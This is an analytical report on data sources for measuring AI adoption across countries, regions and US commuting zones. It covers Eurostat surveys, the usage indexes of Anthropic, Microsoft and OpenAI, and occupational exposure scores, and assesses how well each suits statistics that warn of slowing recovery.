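The Danish figures for 2021 and 2023 look suspect. A fall from 24% to 15.2% would mean that more than a third of Danish firms using AI had given it up while the EU rate rose slightly. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the fall. Even if both figures had the largest standard error allowed, their difference would have a standard error of 2.8 points, and the fall is about three times that. It is more likely that the Danish office changed how it asked the question, or that firms understood it differently.

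One such error can dominate a statistic computed from 27 countries. If the EU rate is used as the average, Denmark alone contributed about 10 squared percentage points to the variance between countries in 2021 and about 2 in 2023. An analyst looking for a warning would have seen the countries become more alike, mostly because of one country's doubtful figure.

Some reported increases are too small to be certain. Dell'Anna and Yilmaz (2025), in *AI on the rise among European businesses*, report that AI use grew in every member state between 2023 and 2024, but in Portugal it grew by only 0.8 percentage points. If the survey were only as precise as the rules require, an increase of that size could easily be due to chance.

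By early December 2026, Eurostat had not released its EU-wide results for 2026, which it normally publishes in December or January, but Finland had published its own. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) shows that the share of enterprises using AI rose 17 percentage points in a year to 55%. Among enterprises with at least 100 employees, 83% used AI. With adoption already this high, Finland's rate must soon level off, even if firms keep giving more work to AI.

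The 2026 survey keeps the same eight technologies but introduces a new version of the EU's industrial classification, NACE. This should affect national totals only slightly, since the survey covers nearly the same activities as before. It disrupts comparisons between industries more, because it splits the old information and communication category, where AI use was highest in 2021, into one category for publishing and broadcasting and another for telecommunications and computing. Countries may also add finance to the survey.

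Even without these breaks, a yearly survey could detect slow recovery only once it had become very slow. If a disturbance shrank by 10% each month, only 28% of it would remain after a year.

### Regions and industries as additional units

Regional results would help by providing more units to compare. In NUTS, the EU's classification of its territory, the middle level (NUTS 2) consists of regions that usually have between 800,000 and 3 million inhabitants. Eurostat published ICT results for these regions until 2010 and has accepted them again since 2023, but only from countries that volunteer. The regulations for the 2025 and 2026 surveys require results by industry and size class but not by region.

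Eurostat's *Artificial Intelligence By NACE Rev. 2 Activity And NUTS 2 Region* (2025) covered 2023 and 2024 when it was updated in April 2025. Each region therefore has only one pair of successive values, which is not enough to distinguish slow recovery from lasting differences between regions.

The table also may not cover every region. The EU has 242 NUTS 2 regions under the 2021 version of the classification. Poland, which has 17 of them, sent no regional results for 2024, and its statistical office turns down requests for more regional detail because a suitable sample would cost too much. That leaves at most 225 regions, and fewer if other countries also withheld results. Five of the 225 are whole countries, such as Estonia and Luxembourg, which are already counted among the 27 member states. Until someone counts the regions with data for each year, 27 is the safe number of European units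 to assume.

The regional rates would also be less precise than the national ones. If the 157,000 enterprises were spread evenly over all 242 regions and responded at the Polish rate, each region would have about 440 usable answers. A rate of 20% would then have a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, about the same as for an average American state.

Eurostat counts an enterprise with branches in several regions where it has its headquarters, and says in its manual that this makes a geographical breakdown "of limited use". A supermarket chain run from Madrid would raise the rate for Madrid even if all its AI was in warehouses in Andalusia. Large enterprises use AI more and often have their headquarters in capitals, so this method exaggerates the contrast between a capital and its surroundings. That would lower Moran's I, which measures how similar neighbouring regions are, for reasons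 unrelated to how AI spreads. The US Census Bureau handles the headquarters problem by leaving multi-state firms out of its state rates.

Dividing each country by industry gives a larger and better documented set of units. National offices had to report 13 non-overlapping industry groups in 2025, from food and textile manufacturing to administrative services, which gives 351 combinations of country and industry. DBnomics' *Artificial intelligence by NACE Rev. 2 activity* (2025) shows 50 industry groupings in the published table, but many overlap.

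The 5-point limit on the standard error is a serious weakness at this level. Among combinations at that limit, if true rates also had a standard deviation of 5 points, half of the observed variance would be sampling error. AI use also differs widely between industries. In 2021 it was 25% in information and communication, 17% in professional services, and between 5% and 9% in every other industry. These lasting differences would inflate the pooled coefficient, and removing them would take more years of data than exist under one industrial classification.

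Eurostat can't solve this by following individual firms, because it receives only totals. Its published rates are a repeated cross-section, although part of the sample stays the same from one survey to the next. Poland surveys all its large firms every year. Ireland's statistical office, the CSO, described a similar arrangement in 2020, with some companies included in every survey and smaller ones rotated. National offices hold the firm-level records, and in some countries researchers can link them across surveys.

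### Countries outside the EU

The survey also runs in Norway, Iceland and countries that hope to join the EU. Eurostat's main report on the subject, *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026), includes results for some of the Western Balkans, according to Western Balkans Info Hub's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union*. DBnomics lists 36 geographical entries in the national table, but some are EU totals, so the survey covers somewhat over 30 countries at most.

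The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, helps to develop Eurostat's questions each year and extends the comparison by compiling similar statistics from members outside Europe, such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. These countries run their own surveys, so the OECD can't change the question firms answered or when they answered it, but it can match the size classes and industries afterwards.

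The EU rate of 20.0% for 2025 is not directly comparable with the 18% of American firms in the Census Bureau's supplement of that winter. Unlike the EU rate, the American figure includes finance, health care and firms with fewer than ten people, which make up most businesses. The questions also differ. The American rate jumped after the question was reworded in November 2025, which suggests that wording alone could explain a gap of several points between countries.

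Such differences do the most harm to an early-warning statistic when one country revises its questionnaire and the others don't. Adding ten countries with independent surveys would modestly increase the number of units, but it would also add ten sources of such breaks in the data.

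## What do AI developers' usage records show by country and state?

AI developers can measure use from their system logs, without a survey. A single company's records apply one definition everywhere, which avoids the differences in wording and timing that weaken comparisons between national surveys. The records also extend far beyond Europe and the United States. But they cover only people who use that company's products, whereas a statistical office samples from a register of all businesses.

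Three companies publish usage figures by location. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers countries and regions within them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, covers countries and US states. Microsoft covers countries.

### How Anthropic builds its index

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and public data files on how people use Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gave the first results by country and state. Its analysis started from a random sample of 1 million conversations from 4 to 11 August 2025 on the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website. Anthropic excluded conversations it had flagged as possible violations of its rules.

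A Claude model then labelled each conversation. One label gives the closest matching task in O*NET, an American catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. Another describes how the user worked with Claude, such as handing over a whole task or revising a draft over several rounds. Anthropic located each conversation by its IP address. It discarded traffic from hosting services and from virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location.

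Anthropic releases only totals, each covering at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. The minimums are 500 conversations and 250 accounts for categories of request that Claude itself creates.

The labels depend on the model that assigns them. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August sample with the older model from their previous report, the share of conversations counted as automated was 45% instead of 49%. A new classifier can therefore break a time series, much as a new question does in a survey. Counts of conversations by place avoid this problem, but they give a person who opens ten chats a day ten times the weight of someone who opens one. One person's chats also tend to be alike, so 1,000 conversations reveal less about a place than 1,000 people would.

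Anthropic has released data six times. The release dates up to March 2026 come from the description that Anthropic (2025) attaches to its dataset.

| Conversations collected | Published | Results by place |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 10 February 2025 | No |
| February to March 2025 | 27 March 2025 | No |
| 4 to 11 August 2025 | 15 September 2025 | Yes |
| 13 to 20 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | Yes |
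| 5 to 12 February 2026 | 24 March 2026 | Yes |
| April and May 2026 | 26 June 2026 | Yes, by month |

The three one-week samples from 2025 and 2026 are hard to use as a time series because they are unevenly spaced. The second began 101 days after the first, and the third 84 days after the second. If half of a disturbance remained after 84 days, 43% would remain after 101, so a place that recovered at a constant speed would seem to change speed.

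A single week can also be unrepresentative. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November to 12% in February, and *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes some of the fall to winter holidays in certain countries. In any country whose students were on holiday that week, the drop in use would have looked like declining interest in AI.

In June 2026 Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with daily samples of conversations, and it now publishes monthly totals. A short sample can miss how much use varies from day to day. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and on 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

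So far there are only two months of these totals. In mid-November 2026, the last update listed on Anthropic's dashboard was still 26 June.

### Places, minimum counts and missing business use

The August 2025 sample contained conversations from 164 countries and territories for which Anthropic had population figures, and from all 50 US states and Washington, D.C. From January 2026 the files also include regions of other countries, such as Luanda in Angola. According to Anthropic's *Data Documentation*, some countries have no regional results because Anthropic could not match its location codes to the international standard.

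The processed files include only countries with at least 200 conversations and regions with at least 100. The raw files apply only the lower privacy minimums. Even if every conversation came from a different person, the standard error would be about 7% for a count of 200 and 10% for a count of 100. Researchers can get more countries and regions from the raw files, but the added places have much noisier counts.

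Businesses often use Claude through its application programming interface (API), which lets them build the model into their own software. The API data in the January 2026 release have no geographic breakdown, and the March and June 2026 reports present no API results for individual countries or states. The country and state figures therefore omit much of the use that matters most for delegation, since API customers hand over tasks outright far more often than Claude.ai users do.

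Adding locations would only partly help, because an API request usually comes from a company's server. That server may be in a Virginia data centre even when the company using it is an insurer in Ohio.

### The Anthropic AI Usage Index

Large places have more conversations simply because more people live there. Anthropic corrects for this with the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI):

AUI = a place's share of Claude usage / its share of the working-age population

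California accounted for 25.3% of US conversations in August 2025 and has about 11.9% of the country's working-age people (ages 15 to 64), so its AUI was 25.3/11.9, or 2.13. This means Californians used Claude about twice as much as expected from their share of the working-age population.

Appel and colleagues found that Israel had the highest AUI, at 7.00, followed by Singapore at 4.57 and Australia at 4.10. The United States scored 3.62, Germany 1.84, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. A country with 1% more income per working-age person had about 0.7% more Claude use per person.

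A country's AUI depends on which other countries are included in the calculation. The United States accounted for 21.6% of conversations and had an AUI of 3.62, which implies that it has 6.0% of the working-age population. Its actual share of the world's working-age population is about 4%, so the calculation most likely leaves out countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, such as China. If Anthropic entered a large new market, the AUI of every other country could change even if their residents used Claude as before.

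State scores are measured against the American average, so they have to be multiplied by 3.62 before they can be compared with country scores. The lowest state's AUI was 0.21, which is 0.76 on the international scale, nearly three times India's score.

Because the AUI compares shares, it can't show overall growth. If everyone used Claude twice as much, every AUI would stay the same. A change in one big country's use also changes every other country's AUI. If Americans used Claude 50% more and use elsewhere stayed the same, total use would rise by 10.8%, and the AUI of every other country would fall by nearly 10%.

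Small states have conversation counts close to the minimum. Wyoming has roughly 0.17% of the US population, and its AUI in August 2025 was between 0.21 and 0.42. The sample has about 216,000 American conversations, so between 80 and 150 would have come from Wyoming. Chance alone could therefore determine whether the state appears in the processed data.

Unusual activity is another source of error. Utah had an AUI of 3.78, just behind Washington, D.C. at 3.82 and far ahead of California. Appel and colleagues found that a notable fraction of Utah's use might come from coordinated abuse, but concluded from further checks that it did not drive their results. Variance and skewness would be more sensitive to such an outlier.

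*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation in AUI between states. Usage per person became more even across states between August and November 2025, but a state's mix of jobs changes slowly. The AUI therefore has lasting differences between states, as do the Census Bureau's adoption rates.

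### Microsoft's estimates for countries

Microsoft tries to measure the share of people who use any generative AI product, including those of its competitors. Its figure, called AI User Share, is much closer to an adoption rate than the AUI is. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, calculate it for 147 economies:

AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

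The first term comes from Windows computers whose owners let Microsoft collect diagnostic data. These records include visits to sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Misra and colleagues exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of use in a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that this threshold covers all tracked activity, not just time spent on AI.

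The other two terms extend the estimate to people without Windows computers. Microsoft uses its own records and Windows's market share to estimate the number of desktop devices in each country, then adds phones using the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. This assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers the same way they split the rest of their internet use. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to check.

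Finally, they subtract people who use AI on both kinds of device. If 20% of a population used AI on a computer and 15% on a phone, the estimate would be 20 + 15 − 3, or 32%. The 3% is 20% of 15%, which assumes that the two habits are unrelated. But someone who uses ChatGPT on a computer is more likely to use it on a phone too, so the total is probably somewhat too high.

Two other adjustments distort comparisons between countries more. In one, Microsoft blends a country's own figure with the global average if few users there share diagnostic data, as in parts of Europe particularly. Suppose that 40% of a country's tracked users use AI, the global figure is 20%, and users there share data at half the average rate. Microsoft would give the two figures equal weight and get 30%. This halves the country's distance from the average and cuts its contribution to the variance between countries by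 three quarters.

Microsoft's other adjustment is to group small countries and those with little traffic into regions. For example, it put Ethiopia, Uganda, Tanzania and five neighbours into one East African region. Our World in Data notes that such countries receive their region's average, so several in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. Treating them as separate units would raise Moran's I because Microsoft assigned neighbours the same value.

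Microsoft published estimates for the first and second halves of 2025 and then switched to quarterly estimates. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts global AI diffusion at 17.8%, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025 and 15.1% in the first. The switch creates a break in the series because a three-month average smooths out less short-term variation than a six-month one. This alone could raise the variance between countries.

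So far, the estimates for most countries have moved together. Of the 25 leading economies, 23 gained between 2.0 and 3.8 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates gained 6.1 points to reach 70.1%, and South Korea gained 6.4 points to reach 37.1%. Microsoft links South Korea's earlier growth to the release of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that was substantially better in Korean. Testing for recovery requires local shocks like this one, and most of these countries had hardly any.

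Iran and Russia are among the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest in Microsoft's list, with increases of 31% and 25% since the first half of 2025, but Misra and colleagues had warned that the records for both countries were limited and the estimates might be incomplete.

### OpenAI's rankings

The first version of OpenAI's public dataset, Signals, uses a sample of 100,000 messages for each month since July 2024, all from adults with individual ChatGPT accounts, according to OpenAI's February 2026 guide. Software sorts the messages by topic, by whether they concern work, and by whether the user wants information, wants something done or is just expressing a view. OpenAI estimates locations from approximate IP data and warns that they may be wrong for VPNs, proxies and mobile networks.

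OpenAI also adds random noise to its counts so that the published figures reveal almost nothing about any single message. The noise has the same typical size for large and small counts, so it distorts the figures for small places most. Small places have few messages even without the noise. A monthly sample of 100,000 messages spread over 144 countries would average fewer than 700 per country.

The data have become more detailed since then. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) introduced figures by country on what people use ChatGPT for. The August release ranks 144 countries by messages per person each quarter. It also estimates how many messages involve images and other media in 126 countries, and the share of messages sent by people over 35 in 111 countries. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, extends the series to September 2026 and has US figures for seven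 quarters.

However, OpenAI publishes the amount of ChatGPT use only as a ranking of countries. This makes two of the main warning statistics, variance and skewness, useless, because the ranks from 1 to 144 always have a variance of 144 × 145/12, or 1,740, and a skewness of zero. A researcher could still test whether neighbouring countries have similar ranks, or whether ranks persist from one quarter to the next. But a country can fall in the ranking while its use grows, if use grows faster in other countries.

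OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* counts adults who were active in the seven days before the start of each month and groups them by their main language. Counting people instead of messages avoids giving heavy users extra weight, but language is a poor substitute for country. For instance, Spanish-speaking users in Mexico, Spain and the United States are grouped together.

### One company's customers

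The sources differ on which countries use AI most. In Eurostat's 2025 results, AI use was five times as common among Danish enterprises as among Polish ones. Microsoft's estimates of the share of people using AI in the first quarter of 2026 are nearly equal, at 31.2% for Denmark and 31.0% for Poland. Some of this discrepancy may arise because firms and individuals behave differently, or because Microsoft's blending pulled both countries' estimates towards the global average. Israel is first in Claude use per person but 13th in Microsoft's ranking.

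Developers also disagree about whether countries' levels of AI use are converging. Microsoft found that the gap in use between the "Global North" and "Global South" widened from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, though the ratio between the two rose only from 1.75 to 1.79. In Anthropic's data, the 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48%. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that countries with low use were catching up in the second quarter of 2026, with Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rising most in its ranking.

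OpenAI's finding covers a later period, so all three companies could be right. But its published ranks aren't enough to confirm that the gap is closing, because when a country such as Peru moves up, another has to move down, and the spread of ranks stays the same.

Competition between products can distort any single developer's records. Suppose 100,000 people in a state use AI and 10,000 of them use Claude. If 5,000 ChatGPT users switch to Claude, Anthropic's count rises by half, although adoption in the state has not changed. A price cut or an advertising campaign could cause such a switch in one country and not in its neighbours. After it ended, the count might drift back, and an analyst could easily mistake this for a society recovering from a disturbance.

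Claude's users are also unusual. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage records, about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of American jobs. Anthropic notes that the 30% figure is close to those occupations' share of Claude use. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, but people who answer a survey may not be typical of all users.

This mix changes as the technology spreads. According to *Learning curves*, sign-ups rose from around February 2026 and brought in more casual users, while personal conversations grew from 35% to 42% of the total between November and February. A state's AUI can therefore change because new people start using Claude, even if earlier users don't change how they use it.

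New products change what gets counted. Programmers have been moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software with little supervision, and Anthropic counted much of this traffic under the API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API data. A programmer in Seattle who switched would no longer have been counted in Washington State's total, even though they were probably giving AI more work than before.

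From June 2026, Anthropic counted ordinary chats together with sessions in Cowork, a product for long tasks, so a session in which Claude works alone for hours adds as much to a country's count as a short chat asking for a recipe.

OpenAI's data on individual users have a similar gap. They exclude enterprise accounts and Codex, its coding tool, and OpenAI says they probably underrepresent business and technical use. Both companies' figures by place therefore cover individuals' chats better than the work that firms delegate to AI.

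AI developers publish usage data voluntarily, so they can change their measures or stop releasing them. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), a commentary on the January release, commends Anthropic for publishing data it has no obligation to release. A statistical office can also change a survey, as the Census Bureau has done, but it has no competitors who might profit from the results.

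### Access for outside researchers

*Enabling independent research* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a pilot of one partial remedy, in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Anthropic's usage data. A Stanford laboratory examined how people divide work with Claude, an Oxford laboratory studied how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the time saved by coding tools. Each group analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

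The researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received categories and percentages. Anthropic could review the results for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that might help people break its rules, but the researchers were otherwise free to publish findings the company disliked. Anthropic altered or removed some categories that described ways around its safeguards and told the researchers what it had changed. The changes affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study.

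This arrangement lets outsiders choose the questions, but the answers are hard to check. A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and nobody can read the originals to find the mistake. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude data does.

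None of the three projects was designed to compare places, and the samples would have been small for that purpose. At the rates of August 2025, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain only 20 to 40 from Wyoming. The samples also came from a single spring, which is too short a period to study slow recovery. Anthropic says the pilot was slow and took a lot of work, and it has not yet decided how far it can expand the programme. It has published the aggregate data from all three projects.

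## Can measures of exposure by commuting zone stand in for adoption?

Fifty US states or 27 EU countries are few units for a statistic such as skewness. Economists who study automation usually compare commuting zones, which are groups of US counties within which most residents both live and work. The 722 zones on the US mainland cover the countryside as well as the cities. A zone is also closer to a single labour market than a state is. For example, a factory closure in Buffalo affects nearby employers far more than those in Manhattan, although both are in New York State.

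The Census Bureau's business survey is too small to give adoption rates for commuting zones. Each wave gets roughly 20,000 responses, an average of about 28 for each of the 722 zones. Researchers therefore use exposure measures, which estimate how much of an area's work a technology could do. They can calculate these for every zone from employment data, without a survey about AI.

### How to build an exposure measure

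An exposure measure multiplies local employment shares by national scores and adds up the results:

exposure of zone c = Σₖ (share of zone c's workers in occupation k) × (national score of occupation k)

Some versions use industries instead of occupations. Suppose there are three occupations and two zones:

| Occupation | National score | Share of workers in Zone A | Share of workers in Zone B |
|---|---|---|---|
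| Office staff | 0.6 | 50% | 20% |
| Nurses | 0.3 | 30% | 30% |
| Builders | 0.1 | 20% | 50% |

Zone A's exposure is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.41. Zone B's is 0.26. The whole difference comes from the mix of jobs, because the formula gives office staff the same score in both zones, even if those in Zone A use AI all day and those in Zone B have never tried it.

### Routine jobs and robots

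Autor and Dorn (2013) classified some occupations as routine. If those occupations score 1 and all others score 0, a zone's exposure is the share of its workers in routine jobs.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, scored 19 industries by how quickly they took up industrial robots between 1993 and 2007. An industry's score is the increase in robots per thousand workers, minus the increase that would have occurred if robots had grown only as fast as the industry's output. They averaged the scores from Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. Using European data helps to separate advances in the technology from domestic reasons American firms might have had for buying robots, such as union pressure on wages in the car industry. They used local employment shares from 1970, before modern robots could have affected them.

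They then compared changes in employment between 1990 and 2007 across the 722 zones, controlling for demographics, the size of manufacturing, Chinese imports and routine jobs. In zones with one more robot per thousand workers of exposure, the share of the population in work fell by 0.45 percentage points more, with a standard error of 0.06. Exposure was not related in this way to employment trends between 1970 and 1990, so a long-standing decline in the exposed zones is a less likely explanation.

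The effect on the whole country is smaller than a comparison between zones suggests, because goods that robots make more cheaply also benefit people in other zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment share by 0.39 percentage points locally and by about 0.2 percentage points nationally.

These results are strong evidence about the effects of robots, but they don't measure how many robots each zone had, because no data on robot adoption by commuting zone were available. As a partial check, the two economists looked at the locations of robot integrators, companies that install and program robots, and found more integrators in the more exposed zones.

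Robot exposure is also very unevenly distributed across commuting zones. The zones at the 25th and 75th percentiles differ by about one robot per thousand workers, while those at the 1st and 99th differ by about nine. The zone at the 99th percentile is Detroit, and the car industry has 38% of all industrial robots. The skewness of this measure would therefore depend heavily on where the car plants are.

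### Exposure scores for AI

Early AI exposure scores predate today's systems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) rated how suitable occupations were for machine learning, and Webb (2020) looked for overlap between job tasks and patents. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) compared the abilities each occupation requires with what AI systems had been shown to do. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) judged whether a GPT-4-level language model could at least double a worker's productivity in each task. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that pass this test. The score has three versions, which assume progressively more capable AI.

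The think tank Brookings has mapped AI exposure by county and metropolitan area, combining each occupation's AI exposure score with its share of local employment. Large cities with many office workers are the most exposed to AI, whereas robot exposure is highest in parts of the industrial Midwest and Texas, so a measure of robot exposure doesn't show which places are most exposed to AI.

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, which they revised in November 2026, score the same work at four stages of AI: before generative AI, and with chatbots, reasoning models and agents. They date the widespread use of the last three to March 2023, January 2025 and January 2026. They split 19,281 occupational tasks into 99,157 subtasks and had language models from three companies rate each one. A task's score at a given stage is:

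E = [A + B + (100 − C)] / 3

A is the percentage of time that AI could save, B is the percentage of the task that AI could complete without a person, and C is the percentage of the task in which people keep an advantage, for instance because the work requires physical presence or legal authority. If A is 60, B is 40 and C is 50, the score is 50. B comes closest to measuring delegation, but it counts work that people could hand over to AI, whether or not they do.

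Exposure scores can also be based on observed use. For a later county map, Brookings took estimates for each occupation from Anthropic's records of Claude use, with twice as much weight on conversations in which Claude completes a task with little input. This brings the measure closer to delegation, but each occupation still has the same score in every county.

Scores from usage records also depend on how software assigns chats to occupations. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with their own survey of American workers. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 across tasks. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include this task. So a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to edit a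 contract may raise the score for editors, and therefore the measured exposure of places where editors live.

### Why exposure hardly changes

A place's mix of jobs changes slowly, and researchers often hold it fixed on purpose. Acemoglu and Restrepo kept the same base-year shares even when they split their study period in two, because otherwise robot adoption could have changed the measure they were using to explain employment. Fixed shares suit a study of cause and effect, but a warning statistic needs data that change as people's behavior changes.

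In the example above, suppose that over five years 1% of Zone A's workers move from office jobs to nursing and nothing changes in Zone B. Zone A's exposure falls from 0.41 to 0.407. Its distance from the average of the two zones falls from 0.075 to 0.0735, and Zone B's distance falls by the same amount. The pooled lag-one coefficient, which should approach 1 as recovery slows, is 0.0735/0.075, or 0.98. An analyst might conclude that the system is close to a tipping point, but the coefficient is high only because the mix of jobs in each zone barely changed over the five years.

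Updating the scores creates a different false alarm. If better AI raises the score for office staff to 0.8 and for nurses to 0.4, while builders stay at 0.1, Zone A's exposure rises to 0.54 and Zone B's to 0.33. The variance between the zones nearly doubles and the coefficient rises to 1.4, even if nobody in either zone works differently. Changing the model that assigns the scores could have a similar effect. Dominski and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues (2026), who show that scores differ substantially between models.

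More frequent scores would not solve the problem either. A researcher could use the Census Bureau's adoption rates for 19 sectors as national scores and recalculate exposure every two weeks, but the same 19 figures would determine the new values for all 722 zones. The zones would therefore not be 722 independent observations, and most of the precision expected from that many units would be lost. Neighbouring zones often have similar industries, which would also give the measure a high Moran's I whether or not AI habits spread between them.

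Exposure reflects what AI developers make possible and leaves out the choices of workers and firms. Dominski and colleagues regard this as an advantage, but it is the most serious defect for a warning about delegation, because exposure could stay the same while a whole city became dependent on AI in the way Huang and Vishnoi describe.

### How well exposure predicts actual use

The survey by Bick and colleagues allows a direct test of the exposure scores by occupation. It reached about 5,000 people in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, and asked those with jobs whether they used generative AI at work. The table shows how much of the variation in use between occupations each score explains.

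| Exposure score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) | 0.6% |
| Eloundou and colleagues (2024), least capable AI | 4.5% |
| Webb (2020) | 22.8% |
| Eloundou and colleagues (2024), middle version | 40.2% |
| Eloundou and colleagues (2024), most capable AI | 49.6% |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) | 52.9% |

The best predictor dates from before ChatGPT, which suggests that a good score may mostly pick out jobs that involve handling information, and these have changed little since 2021. The newer scores by Dominski and colleagues also do well, in that occupations whose exposure rose more have higher rates of use in the same survey.

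Predictions from the Eloundou scores are far too high for some occupations. The predicted rate of generative AI use was 54% among receptionists, against an actual 7.6%, and 61% among customer service representatives, against an actual 30%. Rigid procedures and rules on confidential data may hold back clerical workers in particular. These errors also distort comparisons between commuting zones. If customer service representatives hold 10% of jobs in one zone and 2% in another, the error for that occupation adds about 2.5 percentage points to the predicted difference in AI use.

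People in the same occupation also differ a great deal in whether they use AI. Detailed occupation explains less than 18% of the variation, and the best exposure scores explain about 9%. Some of the remaining differences would average out across a commuting zone. Others would persist because colleagues copied one another or a large local employer changed its policy. A warning statistic would need data on these local differences, which exposure measures don't capture.

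Countries with higher exposure tend to have much higher AI adoption. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) finds that a country whose exposure is 0.10 higher has about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person. In Microsoft's data, the same difference in exposure is associated with adoption that is 20 percentage points higher. But richer countries tend to have more office jobs, and their residents can more easily afford computers and subscriptions, so the relationship may reflect the effects of income.

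The relationship between exposure and AI use also varies by country. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses survey data on workers in 35 European countries. More exposed occupations had higher AI use in every country, but the slope ranged from about 0.02 in Romania and Portugal to 0.16 in Norway. With the Eloundou scores, a worker whose occupation scored 0.1 higher was 6 percentage points more likely to use AI, or 2.6 points with controls for education, seniority, computer use and employment status. If American commuting zones differ in similar ways, two zones with the same exposure could have quite different levels of use.

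The closest thing to a test within the United States uses Microsoft's estimates of AI use in 3,143 counties and equivalent areas, published in May 2026. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the company's AI User Share from countries to counties. This measure estimates the share of working-age people who use AI. Use is higher where more people work in professional services, information, finance and health care, and lower where more work in manufacturing, farming, construction and mining. These patterns remain after controls for age, income and how urban a county is.

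Exposure measures based on job mix miss some of the places with the highest use. Of the 15 leading counties with at least 10,000 working-age residents, 13 are in the top 5% for their share of people aged 18 to 24, and many have a university nearby. Students without jobs who use ChatGPT to write essays don't appear in employment shares. Microsoft said in Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026) that it intended to repeat the study after three months to see how far use fell in college towns over the summer. An exposure measure with fixed employment shares could not show such a fall.

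Because commuting zones consist of counties, a researcher could combine Microsoft's county figures into estimates of actual use for all 722 zones. But where Microsoft has few users, its model relies on data from neighbouring counties, the age of the population and how urban the county is. The figure for Harding County in New Mexico, which has 635 residents, comes almost entirely from these inputs. The model also assumes that neighbouring counties are alike, which would raise Moran's I in the same way as Microsoft's regional averages for small countries.

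Misra and colleagues tested the model by leaving out one state at a time and predicting its counties from relationships in the rest of the country. Among large counties, the predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full estimates. This supports the model's consistency, but both sets of figures include the same adjustments for access to devices and broadband, which would raise the correlation. No independent county data exist to check either set. The result also means age and urban character largely determine the estimates, and both change about as slowly as the mix of jobs.

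### Exposure as a control, a stratifier and an instrument

Exposure is more useful alongside adoption data than in place of them. As a control, it can remove some of the lasting differences between units that make recovery look slow. In the earlier example with a true coefficient of 0.5, lasting differences with a variance of 4 raised the estimate to 0.875. If exposure accounted for half of that variance, controlling for it would lower the estimate to (2 + 0.67) / (2 + 1.33), or 0.80. Even if exposure accounted for 95% of the variance, the estimate would still be 0.57.

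An analyst could also stratify the 722 zones by exposure, sorting them into ten groups of about 72, and calculate the variance of adoption within each group. Manhattan would then no longer be compared with rural Nebraska. A statistical office could use the same groups to choose a few dozen zones for a larger survey and make sure that they covered the full range of job mixes.

Used as an instrument, exposure would help separate real differences in adoption from measurement errors. An instrument must predict adoption and be unrelated to those errors, and employment counts from a separate source can meet both conditions. Anthropic has used the make-up of each state's workforce in this way to estimate how fast Claude use is evening out. The approach becomes doubtful when something else affects the same occupations at the same time. Dominski and colleagues had to consider remote work and the contraction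 of the technology sector, both of which changed office jobs while AI was spreading.

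## Which sources follow the same firms over time?

Firm panels can show which firms started using AI, which stopped and which later resumed. A single wave of yes-or-no answers shows very little beyond the adoption rate.

### What one answer per firm can show

Give each firm that uses AI the value 1 and every other firm the value 0. If a share p of firms use AI, the average of these values is p. Because 1² is 1 and 0² is 0, the average of the squares is also p. The variance is the average square minus the squared average:

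variance = p − p² = p(1 − p)

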